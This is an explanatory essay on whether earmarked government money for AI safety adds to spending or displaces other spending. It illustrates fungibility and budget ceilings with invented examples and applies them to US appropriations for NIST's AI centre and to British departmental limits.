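# Does earmarked public money for AI safety add to spending or displace it?

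## What new public money can displace

AI safety work is research and testing meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Governments fund it largely through agencies that also fund much else. A legislature that wants more of this work can earmark money for it, which means reserving the money for that purpose. Whether an earmark raises spending on its purpose depends on how the agency, the rest of the government and private funders then use their own money. Economists have studied this for decades in other settings, chiefly foreign aid, grants to local governments, and taxes dedicated to schools or roads.

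Suppose an agency spends $10 million a year on AI testing from a $200 million research account. For the coming year, the legislature reserves $15 million for AI testing and adds the same sum to the account, bringing it to $215 million. If the agency keeps its own $10 million in testing, the programme has $25 million, which is $15 million more than before. The agency would also comply with the law if it moved that $10 million to other research, but testing would then have $15 million, only $5 million more than before.

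Now suppose that the agency had already decided, before the legislature acted, to raise testing to $15 million from its own funds. It can use the earmark to pay for the whole programme and spend its own $15 million elsewhere. Testing then gets the same amount as it would have without the earmark. The budget tables will still show a rise from $10 million to $15 million, so a reader comparing the two years will wrongly credit the earmark with the $5 million increase.

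The effect of an earmark should be measured against a baseline, the spending assumed to happen without it. American budget offices use "baseline" differently. *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), the standard reference from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes a projection in which each annually funded programme receives its last appropriation again, adjusted for inflation. For the invented agency, that projection is about $10 million, whatever its managers had planned. Budget offices use it to score bills, but it is a poor guide to what an agency would have done.

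The displacement rate is the share of each earmarked dollar offset by a fall in other spending, and additionality is one minus that rate. In the testing programme, the displacement rate is zero if the agency keeps its $10 million in place, two thirds if it withdraws the $10 million, and one if it had planned to spend $15 million and withdraws all of it.

### When an earmark binds

In *The Earmarked Money Illusion*, the philosopher Irvine (1990) describes a government that plans to spend $5 million on food and $10 million on guns. After receiving a $5 million gift for food only, it spends $5 million on food and $15 million on guns. The whole gift is spent on food, but its effect is to increase spending on guns. Irvine concludes that governments can rarely earmark revenue in any meaningful sense. That conclusion is too broad, because the government in his example already planned to spend as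 much on food as the gift required. The same is true of his state lottery example, in which $50 million is raised for schools that already receive $200 million. *The Effects of Dedicating Tax Revenues* (Crowley and Hoffer, 2012) gives a similar example, with $50 of new tax money and an education budget of $100. An earmark larger than a programme's planned budget would increase spending on that programme.

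If a budget holder would have spent *b* on the programme without the earmark, and withdraws *w* of its own money in response to an earmark of *E*, spending on the programme becomes *b* − *w* + *E*. The gain over the baseline is *E* − *w*, and the displacement rate in the programme is *w*/*E*. The holder cannot withdraw more than it was going to put in, so *w* is at most *b*. It also has no obvious reason to push the total below the *b* it wanted to spend, so *w* should not exceed *E*. The smallest gain to expect is then *E* − *b* if *E* is larger than *b*, and zero otherwise.

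An earmark constrains a budget holder only where it exceeds what they would have spent anyway. If an agency planned to spend $10 million on testing and the law reserves $15 million, the agency must fund $5 million of extra testing but can decide how to use the $10 million it had already planned to spend. If it had planned to spend $15 million, the earmark requires no extra testing. If nothing was planned, as with a new institute that no one would otherwise have funded, there is no existing money to withdraw, so the full $15 million adds to the programme's funding, though it may not add to spending more widely.

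*A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) gives the textbook version of the rule. A government divides its money between defence and education, and a donor then gives it aid for education only. The government can now buy more of both, but it must buy at least as much education as the aid alone would pay for. If it would choose to spend some of its own money on education anyway, this restriction doesn't affect its choice, and the aid works like untied cash.

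An earmark that does not bind works like unrestricted cash, which can still raise spending on testing slightly. Suppose an agency would put five cents of each extra unrestricted dollar into testing, so an extra $15 million would raise its preferred spending on testing by $750,000. If it had planned to spend $10 million, it would now want to spend $10.75 million, and a new $15 million earmark would bind by requiring it to spend more. If it had planned to spend $15 million, it would now want to spend $15.75 million, so the earmark would not bind and testing would gain $750,000 only because the agency's budget had grown. Even that gain would disappear if the legislature had reserved the $15 million within an unchanged $200 million account.

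Fungibility is a budget holder's ability to offset an earmark by moving its own money elsewhere. A budget holder may not use that ability, and Leiderer (2012), in *Fungibility and the Choice of Aid Modalities*, rightly complains that writers on aid use the word for both the ability and its use. A legislature may require the agency to maintain its earlier spending. Feyzioglu and his co-authors doubt that outsiders can check compliance well, since they must infer from past budgets what the recipient would have spent, and past budgets are a poor guide when resources vary widely from year to year. An agency may also leave its money where it was out of habit, or because its managers fear the committee that wrote the earmark. Money given for a purpose therefore tends to stay there more than simple theory predicts, which economists call the flypaper effect. Studies disagree about how strong this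 effect is.

### Earmarks, appropriations and payments

In American budget language, an "earmark" in the broad sense is any reservation of money for a purpose. GAO lists two ways a law can do this. It can dedicate a stream of receipts, such as a fuel tax for roads, or it can set aside part of a lump sum. GAO's *Earmarking in the Federal Government* (1995) found that dedicated receipts made up 47 per cent of federal receipts from the public in fiscal year 1994, mostly through trust funds such as those for Social Security and Medicare. Money for AI safety is more often set aside from a larger sum.

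The narrow meaning of "earmark" is the one most Americans know from the news. The Congressional Research Service's *Earmark Disclosure Rules in the House* (2026) sets out the House rule, which covers a specific amount, included mainly at a member's request, for a named recipient, state, locality or district, outside any formula or competition. The House often labels these items Community Project Funding. "Congressionally directed project" is a clearer name and leaves "earmark" free for the broad meaning. Congress observed a moratorium on such projects from 2011 until the Congress of 2021–2022 lifted it. A line that reserves $15 million for an agency's own testing programme, with no named outside recipient or place, is an earmark in the broad sense but not a congressionally directed project.

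Several legal steps separate a vote for AI testing from a payment to someone who tests AI. An authorisation sets up a programme or permits a later appropriation for it, sometimes with a maximum amount. It supplies no money unless the same law also grants power to spend. An appropriation grants legal power to spend a stated sum. The agency obligates the money when it legally commits to pay, for instance by signing a contract or employing staff. Spending in the strict sense, which budget documents call outlays, happens when the agency pays.

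The gaps between authorisation, appropriation and payment are large. According to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), 22 per cent of the new spending power proposed for fiscal year 2027 ($1,820 billion out of $8,346 billion) will lead to payments only in later years. An analyst who compares a $15 million appropriation with first-year payments of $6 million may mistake the $9 million difference for displacement when the agency has not paid it out yet. The opposite error is to count a $15 million authorisation as new money before any of it has been appropriated. Analysts should compare appropriations with appropriations and payments with payments over the same years.

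A ceiling is a limit on total spending that a committee, department or agency must fit its programmes within. When a ceiling holds, adding money in one place requires cutting it in another, and budget procedure determines where the cut is made.

### The levels at which money gives way

A displacement rate means little without the level at which it was measured. The narrowest level is the programme itself, where the agency may withdraw its own contribution. The next level includes other AI safety work, such as grants for research on how to evaluate models, and the one after that includes all research in the same account, most of which may have nothing to do with AI. The broadest levels add the rest of public spending, and then the taxes and borrowing that pay for it. Foundations, companies and researchers outside government can also respond to the new money.

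In a hypothetical case with invented figures, the agency discussed earlier withdraws all $10 million of its own money from testing once the $15 million earmark arrives. It gives $4 million to other AI safety research and $6 million to battery research. The legislature has a spending ceiling, so it funded the earmark by cutting $15 million from a department that does no AI safety work. A foundation that had planned to give $3 million for AI testing outside government decides that the need has passed and gives the money to a museum.

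| Level | Change against the baseline | Displacement rate | Additionality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI testing in the agency | +$5 million | 67% | 33% |
| All AI safety work in the agency | +$9 million | 40% | 60% |
| The agency's whole research account | +$15 million | 0% | 100% |
| All public spending | $0 | 100% | 0% |
| AI safety work inside and outside government | +$6 million | 60% | 40% |

The $15 million earmark adds its full amount to the research account, but it adds nothing to public spending as a whole because it displaces an equal amount elsewhere. As the boundary widens, the share of the earmark that is additional rises from the programme to the account, because the account still holds the money that left the programme. It then drops to zero at the next level, where the ceiling takes effect.

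If the legislature had left the account at $200 million and the agency had still kept its own $10 million in testing, the programme would have gained the full $15 million and other research in the account would have lost the same amount. Additionality would then be 100 per cent for the programme but zero for the account as a whole. Someone who looked only at the testing budget would miss the cut to other research, such as work on batteries.

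When the government's total spending rises, the extra $15 million must come from taxpayers, now or later, and they will spend less on something else. When the new money comes from outside, as with foreign aid, the government can instead tax or borrow less. Feyzioglu and his co-authors found no tax relief in 14 developing countries, where aid added to total government spending. In three of the five sectors they examined, however, governments cut their own contributions when earmarked loans arrived. When they added more countries, total spending no longer rose by the full amount of the aid. Crowley and Hoffer measured spending on the named purpose, on other purposes and in total in American states. They found that several dedicated taxes raised total spending with no detectable rise in spending on the purpose named in the law.

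Public spending can change research activity outside the government's own budget. It crowds out private, philanthropic or other research when it causes that research to fall, as when the foundation moves its money to the museum, and crowds it in when it causes a rise. For example, a public testing programme might publish methods that persuade a company to pay for more testing of its own. If the company's addition exceeded any reductions elsewhere, additionality would exceed one. But if the agency spends its $15 million hiring evaluators away from universities that were doing similar work, every dollar may be additional while much of the testing is not, at least until more people train for the field.

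### Claims that advocacy moved public money

Displacement matters to any claim that a small outlay on advocacy moved a large public budget. Suppose that a charity spent $300,000 campaigning for the invented earmark, and that the law would not have passed without the campaign, which is a separate claim and often hard to prove. Gross leverage, the public dollars moved per advocacy dollar before subtracting anything displaced, is 50. But AI safety work inside and outside government grew by only $6 million, or $20 per advocacy dollar, and total public spending did not grow at all, so the campaign changed what the money bought. Devarajan and Swaroop warn in *The implications of foreign aid fungibility for development assistance* that the usual ways of judging aid go wrong when it pays for something the recipient would have done anyway. Similarly, the quality of the tests that the $15 million paid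 for is little evidence of what the earmark added. Net leverage is the value gained per advocacy dollar after subtracting the value of what was displaced. Estimating it requires judging what the other department's lost $15 million and the foundation's $3 million would have achieved, and crediting the safety and battery research that the agency's released money now buys. The gross figure of 50 cannot establish that the campaign was an excellent use of $300,000, though a donor who thinks AI safety work far more valuable than the spending it replaced may still judge that it was.

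## How budget ceilings decide which spending gives way

Estimating displacement starts with identifying which budget ceiling applies to the money and who can move money under that ceiling. When a subcommittee of Congress adds $15 million for AI testing to its bill, its members usually choose what to cut, whereas an agency's managers choose if the agency pays for the same testing out of an existing account.

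### From the overall total to the reserved sum

Congress funds most agencies through 12 annual appropriations bills, and this money is called discretionary spending. *Appropriations Watch*, a tracker from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a Washington research group, describes the intended process. The two chambers agree a budget resolution, which gives the appropriations committees one total for the year, the "302(a) allocation". Each committee divides its total among 12 subcommittees, in shares called "302(b) allocations". Each subcommittee then writes a bill that splits its share among accounts, and it may reserve part of an account for one purpose. Money for the federal AI centre comes at the end of this process, within the budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is funded by the bill for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies.

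When the House Appropriations Committee started work on fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the legal caps on discretionary spending had expired after fiscal 2025 and Congress had adopted no budget resolution. The committee so lacked an enforceable total, as it acknowledged in its report, reproduced in Hill Heat's *Continuation of full committee markup of fiscal year 2027 financial services* (2026). It had acknowledged the same a year earlier in its *Interim Suballocation of Budget Allocations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). In both years it set interim allocations instead, approving those for fiscal 2027 by 32 votes to 28. Congress's budget office still measures bills against such figures, as CBO (2026) did for each House subcommittee in fiscal 2026. An interim allocation therefore works as a ceiling, but the majority that set it can revise it.

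The ceiling is also split between defence and non-defence spending. The House Appropriations Committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, divides the bill's total into $7.234 billion for defence and $70.107 billion for everything else. The same subcommittee's final figures for 2026, in the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, were $6.604 billion and $71.407 billion. The total fell by $670 million, but the non-defence part, which pays for civilian science, fell by $1.3 billion. The non-defence figure is the relevant one for estimating what a NIST programme displaced.

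### Comparing the two chambers' totals

The House committee's total for the 2027 bill is $77.341 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives a total of $81.060 billion. An analyst has to check that both committees counted the same way before interpreting the difference, because two ways of counting are in use and their totals differ by billions of dollars.

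Both committees put the 2026 law at $78.0 billion, but the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) puts it at $82.619 billion. The higher figure counts only new appropriations, leaving out scorekeeping adjustments and rescissions, which cancel money Congress granted earlier. One such adjustment concerns the Crime Victims Fund, which holds criminal fines. Congress limits how much the fund can pay out in a year, and scorekeepers treat the limit as a saving that makes room for other spending.

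The House summary for 2027 can mislead in the same way. Its totals for the Commerce Department, the Justice Department, science and the related agencies add up to $81.1 billion, almost exactly the Senate's headline figure, so a reader comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the chambers agreed.

The Senate committee proposes about $3.7 billion more than the House, or 5 per cent. The two totals are comparable if the Senate's $81.1 billion is a net figure, like the House's $77.3 billion, and it very probably is. The Senate committee describes its figure as consistent with the subcommittee's allocation, and lists $1.95 billion from the Crime Victims Fund separately. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists about $44.3 billion for NASA, the National Science Foundation and the main Commerce agencies. If the $81.1 billion were gross,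 no more than about $36.7 billion would remain for the Justice Department and the smaller agencies, some $1.5 billion less than their gross total in 2026. Such a cut would be odd in a bill that raises the FBI's budget.

A bill with a larger total can still give some agencies less. The Senate draft would give the National Science Foundation $8.8 billion, compared with $7 billion in the House bill, but it would give NIST only $1.1 billion, compared with the House's $1.3 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the draft on 12 November, and its cover describes it as a working text to prepare for the committee's vote.

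### Who may move money beneath the ceiling

The wording of a budget line determines whether it reserves money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), provides $590 million for the International Trade Administration. The agency must spend "not less than" $16.4 million of that on enforcing trade rules against China, and may spend an amount "not to exceed" $294,300 on official hospitality abroad. The minimum can force the agency to spend more on enforcement than it planned, but the agency could spend nothing on hospitality and still comply with the maximum.

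"Up to" sets a maximum, just as "not to exceed" does, though this is easy to miss in a press release. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, Congress directed no less than $55 million to AI research at NIST for fiscal 2026, and up to $10 million of it to expanding that work through the AI centre. NIST could have met both requirements by spending the full $55 million on other AI research.

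Those two phrases were in the joint explanatory statement, where the committees set out how they expect agencies to use the money, and not in the law itself. An agency that departs from such a statement breaks no law, though Congress may penalize it in the next year's bill. Congress can make the statement binding by referring to it in the statute. The Senate draft does this for $357.8 million of economic development assistance, which the department must spend in the amounts listed in a table in the explanatory statement. The Senate's foreign affairs bill goes further and makes the amounts in the statement's tables minimums, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations*. An analyst who finds a sum for AI safety in an explanatory statement should therefore look for a matching clause in the bill before calling it a binding earmark.

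After the bill passes, the agency can still move some money. Reprogramming moves money between activities within one account, and agencies can usually do it after notifying the appropriations committees. A transfer moves money from one account to another and needs permission in law. Under the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, each agency must submit an operating plan within 45 days of the law's enactment, and the committees judge later movements against that plan. Outsiders can better see what an agency cut by comparing successive operating plans than by comparing successive laws, since a law may list only the account and not the activities within it.

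Money can also leave an account when one agency pays another for services, which the Economy Act permits. The September issue of *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, describes a House hearing on one such arrangement between the Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health. Republicans defended it as lawful and normal, while Democrats complained that such payments can obscure what Congress decided. Witnesses from GAO and the Congressional Research Service testified that nobody has comprehensive data on how much money moves this way. An agency could take its own money out of AI testing and spend it on another department's services without any change in the appropriations tables.

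Members who sit on neither subcommittee can try to add money when a bill reaches the floor. In the House, a member who proposes an increase normally has to pair it with an equal cut elsewhere in the same bill, or another member can have the amendment ruled out of order. This is the only stage at which someone writes down which spending gives way. The named cut is good evidence of displacement in the House bill but weaker evidence of displacement in the law, because the House and Senate still have to agree on a final text and may restore the money and take it from another line.

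### What happened when fiscal 2027 began without a budget

When Congress has not finished its spending bills by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at existing funding levels (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Existing programmes continue at roughly last year's rate, but a programme that the new bill would create generally gets nothing until that bill passes, unless the resolution includes an exception for it. Congress calls these exceptions anomalies, and the White House sends a list of those it wants. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reports that the November 2026 list included $5 billion for missile defence and more than $21 billion for two submarine programmes. A $10 million AI safety programme would have to compete for attention with requests of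 that size.

President Trump signed the continuing resolution for fiscal 2027 on 2 September 2026, and it runs through 11 December. By 30 November, none of the 12 annual appropriations bills had become law. The House had passed three and the Senate none. On 2 December, the parties were still discussing whether to extend the resolution into late March, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*. The main obstacle was the war in Iran, because Democrats wanted to restrict spending on it.

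Agencies cannot spend the $77.3 billion, the $81.1 billion or any of the 2027 amounts beneath them until Congress passes a full-year bill. If an extension covers the whole year instead, an earmark that appears only in the 2027 bills will never take effect. The delay can also mislead an analyst about the baseline. An agency that expects an earmark may start the work with its own funds while it waits. If it takes those funds back when the earmark arrives, the earmark appears to have fully displaced them, although the agency might have spent nothing if it had not expected the earmark.

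### British limits last longer and leave more to ministers

In Britain, the Treasury sets ceilings for several years at a time through spending reviews. Each department gets one departmental expenditure limit for day-to-day spending and another for capital, which includes most research. Parliament votes the money each year, but MPs cannot add to what ministers request, as members of the US Congress can through floor amendments. A campaign for AI safety money therefore has to persuade a department or the Treasury.

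The Treasury can ring-fence part of a department's limit, so the department cannot spend that part on anything else without the Treasury's consent. A ring fence resembles "not less than" in an American law, and the department's other money for the same purpose can still be moved to other uses. For an unforeseen need, the department can ask for money from the reserve, which the Treasury sets aside within its planned total. A successful claim raises that department's limit but leaves less for other claims, and the Treasury can require the department to repay the money from a later budget.

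A fixed budget can still leave a department room to decide what it funds and when. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) has a research budget of £58.5 billion for the four years from April 2026. It published allocations for £55.4 billion and left £3.1 billion for programmes whose details it had not settled. It also said it would move some money between years, reallocate money from programmes that underspend, and reduce investments that were not delivering. To move money between years, it uses the Treasury's Budget Exchange scheme, under which a department gives up an expected underspend in return for a higher limit later. A fall in one year's figure may therefore reflect a delay rather than a cut.

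Changes elsewhere in DSIT's budget can be large compared with its spending on AI safety. DSIT expects to contribute £2.1 billion to European Union programmes in 2026–27 but says that the exact annual cost may change. A 3 per cent change would exceed the £60 million a year that it plans for the AI Security Institute. When ministers find new money for safety in the middle of a spending review, it may come from a programme that has had too few applicants. That programme's allocation falls, but it wasn't going to spend the money. The new safety spending instead displaces whatever else DSIT would have done with the underspend, which the published table doesn't show.

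The timing of a funding decision matters more in Britain than in the United States. During a spending review, a department can argue that a new programme justifies a higher limit. Once the Treasury has fixed the limit, the department mostly has to fund new programmes from within it.

### Routes around the ceiling

Some public money does not count against an ordinary ceiling, and a programme that gets it need not displace its neighbours. Somebody still pays.

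Congress can designate money as emergency spending, which CBO leaves out when it compares a subcommittee's bill with its allocation. The Senate's 2027 bill for labour, health and education has a base of $209.9 billion, which matches the subcommittee's allocation, plus $1 billion of emergency money for household energy bills. The cost falls on future taxpayers through borrowing. The designation is also hard to get for anything Congress could have planned for. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reported in its November issue that both parties were sceptical when the transport secretary asked for $50.1 billion in emergency money for air traffic control after a nationwide failure had grounded flights.

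Mandatory spending, which standing law provides without an annual vote, also avoids the subcommittees' ceilings. Congress can create it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The administration wanted $350 billion for defence this way in fiscal 2027, including $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that recurring purchases belong in annual bills. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time mandatory requests into the ordinary defence bill to provide stable and predictable funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. By November the reconciliation route seemed closed. A safety institute that hired permanent staff with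 one-time money would also have to compete under the ceiling once that money ran out, so reconciliation would have postponed the displacement by a few years.

Fees are the third route. The House bill would give the patent office $5.16 billion, all from customer fees, and the Justice Department's antitrust division $313 million, which companies planning mergers cover through filing fees. As long as the fees come in, these agencies can grow without leaving less money for the rest of the bill. If receipts fall short, either the agency shrinks or its net cost rises and displaces other spending. A government could charge AI developers for testing in the same way. Those companies may also fund their own safety work, so an analyst would have to check what they cut before concluding that nothing gave way.

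### Whether a fixed ceiling means full displacement

A new programme completely displaces other spending if the subcommittee always spends its full budget and its ceiling would be the same without the programme. Every dollar for the programme is then a dollar less for the others in the bill. The usual reply is that committees and ministers set ceilings with some idea of what they want to fund, so more good claims may produce a higher total.

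Both positions fit one formula. If the ceiling rises by *r* dollars for each dollar the new programme gets, and the subcommittee uses the whole ceiling either way, the other programmes under it together lose 1 − *r* dollars. In the fixed-ceiling argument, *r* is zero. If *r* were 0.1, a $15 million earmark would cost the rest of the bill $13.5 million.

Budget ceilings can change during negotiations. For fiscal 2026, the House Appropriations Committee started at $76.824 billion for Commerce, Justice and Science in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2025), and the Senate Appropriations Committee started at $79.711 billion in *Senate Report 119-44*. They settled on $78.011 billion, almost $1.2 billion above the House figure and $1.7 billion below the Senate's. The 2027 total is also unsettled. According to Steptoe, the parties' overall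 totals were hundreds of billions of dollars apart in November. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) quotes Senator Patty Murray, who will probably lead the Senate committee from January, rejecting a split that she thinks favours defence contractors over everyone else.

This shows that a ceiling under negotiation can rise by far more than a safety programme costs, but not that the programme would cause any of the rise. The dispute is about defence, the war and the general level of domestic spending, and $15 million is about 1 per cent of the amount by which the House moved in 2026. The order of events also supports the fixed-ceiling argument, at least at the committee stage. The House committee approved its allocations on 22 April 2026, eight days before the Commerce, Justice and Science subcommittee approved its bill, so the subcommittee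 was fitting programmes into a total it already had.

Larger demands may raise the total. The National Science Foundation alone accounts for $1.8 billion, nearly half, of the difference between the totals in the two chambers' bills. Senators may have wanted a higher total in order to protect science, or they may have had a higher total for other reasons and spent part of it on science. The published figures are consistent with either explanation. For a single small line, it is safer to assume an *r* close to zero unless there is direct evidence otherwise, such as a negotiator's account that the total went up to make room for it.

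Even where *r* is high, the money has to come from outside the bill, either from another subcommittee if the overall total stays fixed or from taxpayers if it grows. Where *r* is zero, the earmark fully displaces other spending within the bill, but that spending need not be on AI safety, because the same bill pays for prisons, weather satellites and legal aid. What gives way depends on who is writing the bill. The House version would halve the budget of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid for people on low incomes, and raise spending on detaining federal prisoners by a third. A subcommittee with those priorities would probably take $15 million for AI testing from different programs than one that wanted to protect science grants.

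## United States: the AI centre inside the standards agency's budget

The US AI Safety Institute started without an appropriation of its own. For fiscal 2024, the appropriations committees' explanatory statement allowed NIST to use up to $10 million to establish it, while that year's spending law cut NIST's total by more than 10 per cent. NIST could have spent nothing on the institute, and whatever it did spend came from an account that also paid for its other laboratory work. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and security weaknesses. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its funding at $10 million a year for fiscal 2024 through 2026.

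The cut to NIST's budget is weak evidence of what the institute displaced. NIST had a budget of more than $1 billion, so a cut of over 10 per cent was more than ten times the most the institute could have received. NIST's total also includes construction and congressionally directed projects, so a fall in the total does not show how much the laboratories lost. The institute probably did displace other laboratory work, because NIST had to fund it from a shared account, but that would have been just as likely if NIST's total had risen.

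The institute reportedly had a second source of money in 2024, the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs to pay for technology upgrades at civilian agencies. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in fiscal 2025. The source and timing fit, but the entry names neither the fund nor the institute, so it is not enough evidence on its own to add the $4.3 million to the institute's budget.

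If the fund did support the institute, that money displaced different spending than the $10 million did. Congress finances the fund through another appropriations bill, so other agencies' technology projects would have borne the cost first, not NIST's laboratories. The laboratories could have borne some of it later, because agencies repay the fund. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*, GSA set a minimum repayment of 50 per cent for new investments in February 2024 and began to favour full repayment in May 2025. At the 50 per cent minimum, NIST would repay $2.15 million of a $4.3 million investment from its later budgets.

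### The increase in fiscal 2026

NIST's budget rose 60 per cent, from $1.157 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1.847 billion in fiscal 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary* describes $1.25 billion of that as money for research in fields such as AI and quantum information science. About a third of this research money was for congressionally directed projects, for which NIST lists no staff positions of its own.

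Thomas Gates, who directs NIST's budget office, and Christopher Szakal, its director for policy, report the projects separately in *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The projects came to $663 million, with $405 million in the research account and $258 million in the construction account. There were none in 2025, so they made up 96 per cent of the increase. Without them, NIST's budget rose by only $27 million, because funding for building maintenance and repair rose by $40 million while funding for the laboratories fell by $13 million. The American Institute of Physics, whose budget tracker many science lobbyists use, leaves such projects out of its NIST charts unless it says otherwise (*FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology*, 2026).

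The table, from NIST's submission, divides the laboratory money by field, in millions of dollars. It leaves out the congressionally directed projects. The core metrology (measurement science) line pays for much of NIST's traditional work, such as maintaining the national standards for physical units.

| Laboratory line | 2025 | 2026 | Change | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
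| Artificial intelligence | 51.0 | 56.0 | +5.0 | 73.0 | +17.0 |
| Quantum science | 62.0 | 90.0 | +28.0 | 62.0 | −28.0 |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 57.4 | +16.3 | 38.0 | −19.4 |
| Digital technology | 135.2 | 135.2 | 0.0 | 128.1 | −7.1 |
| Core metrology and measurement services | 388.8 | 332.0 | −56.8 | 284.7 | −47.2 |
| Exploratory research | 26.4 | 25.4 | −1.0 | 20.0 | −5.4 |
| Advanced manufacturing | 44.9 | 43.4 | −1.5 | 35.9 | −7.5 |
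| Resilience and fire research | 52.8 | 51.2 | −1.6 | 42.2 | −9.0 |
| Neutron research | 55.0 | 53.3 | −1.7 | 45.3 | −8.1 |
| All laboratory lines | 857.2 | 843.9 | −13.3 | 729.2 | −114.7 |

In fiscal 2026, three NIST budget lines gained a total of $49.3 million and five lost a total of $62.6 million. Core metrology accounted for nine tenths of the losses. AI received only a tenth of the gains, while quantum science received more than half, so these figures are weak evidence that AI grew at the expense of measurement science. If CAISI stayed at $10 million, as FedScoop reports, AI's whole $5 million increase went to work elsewhere in NIST.

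If NIST would otherwise have kept its AI budget at $51 million, the $55 million minimum in the 2026 explanatory statement required $4 million more. NIST's figure of $56 million is $1 million above that minimum. But NIST might have raised its AI budget anyway, since the administration also treats AI as a priority.

The size of the $13 million loss also depends on the baseline. The laboratories received less than in 2025 but far more than the administration had proposed for fiscal 2026. The Senate committee put the proposed cut at $150 million for research and standards work, while Federal Budget IQ's comparison implies a research account about $100 million below its 2025 level. By either estimate, Congress restored most of the money. A defender of core metrology could reasonably blame the remaining loss on the general pressure to cut, and an advocate for quantum science could claim credit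 for some of the restored money.

### Categories created after the money was voted

Congress did not vote on the lines in the table. Until fiscal 2027, NIST's requests divided its research account into laboratory programmes, corporate services, and standards coordination and special programmes. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, notes that the 2027 request replaced these three categories with seven new programmes. NIST then sorted its 2025 and 2026 money into the new categories so that readers could compare the years.

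The sorting requires judgement. Work on a single-ion clock, for instance, could count as quantum science or as core metrology. If NIST classed more of this work as quantum in its 2026 figures than in its 2025 figures, part of the $28 million rise and part of the $57 million fall would come from relabelling existing work. The published tables do not show whether this happened. Finding out would require tracing individual projects through NIST's spending plans for both years.

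The staffing figures are another reason to be careful with the budget figures. NIST lists 141 positions in quantum science for 2025 and 130 for 2026, a fall of 8 per cent in a year when funding for that line rose by 45 per cent. Most of the extra money may have gone to grants and contracts, which would explain the difference. But in seven of the nine lines, the staff at work in 2025 came to between 82 and 84 per cent of the positions. Research groups with separate hiring problems would be unlikely to produce such similar figures. NIST may have divided its staff among the new categories by formula, and it could have divided some of the money in the same way.

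The 2026 amounts were also provisional. NIST published them in April 2026, and in June Gates and Szakal still listed the agency's spending plan for the year as under review in the executive branch. The AI line is probably the most reliable of the new categories, because Congress had already asked for a specific amount of AI research, but the explanatory statement and the budget table may not count exactly the same work.

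### Money that NIST had but did not commit

NIST received $51.0 million for AI in fiscal 2025 and obligated $38.2 million of it, or 75 per cent. It obligated 97 per cent of its quantum science funding and 98 per cent of its biotechnology funding. The $12.8 million in unobligated AI funding exceeded CAISI's entire budget, though NIST does not say how much of it belonged to CAISI.

The staffing table gives little support for unfilled posts as the cause of the delay, since AI had filled about the same share of its positions as quantum science and biotechnology, which used nearly all their money. The delay may have come from grants, contracts or computing purchases, or from the change of administration and the renaming of the institute. Whatever the cause, a shortage of appropriations was not the only limit on AI work at NIST in 2025, and another $10 million might have paid for very little extra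 testing before the year ended.

NIST kept the leftover money. For fiscal 2026 it planned to obligate $70.0 million for AI, with $56.0 million from that year's appropriation and $14.0 million carried over from earlier years. For 2027 it plans to obligate $73.0 million, all from the new appropriation. The AI appropriation would rise by 30 per cent, but planned AI obligations would rise by only 4 per cent. Much of the increase that the administration requested for 2027 would replace the carried-over money.

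That comparison depends on NIST spending all its leftover money in 2026. Budget tables normally include that assumption, but agencies often leave some money unspent. For AI, quantum science and biotechnology together, NIST budgeted $62.7 million for miscellaneous services from outside government in 2026, compared with $8.6 million the year before and $10.9 million in the base for 2027. That jump looks like a placeholder for money NIST had not yet assigned, which raises some doubt that NIST would spend it all in 2026. If some was left at the end of the year, and NIST could spend it together with the new appropriation, AI activity could rise by more than 4 per cent in 2027.

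The unspent balance can be read as evidence both against displacement and for it. A programme can grow on idle money without taking any from its neighbours, so the first few million dollars of growth at CAISI might have cost the other laboratories nothing in the year of spending. But the neutron centre or the fire researchers could have used the idle money if Congress had given it to them.

### The request for fiscal 2027

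In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for $853.9 million for NIST, $993.2 million less than the agency had received for 2026. Two thirds of the reduction is $663 million for congressionally directed projects, which the administration did not ask Congress to fund again. Most of the rest would come from ending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million network of advice centres for small manufacturers, and cutting the laboratories by $114.7 million.

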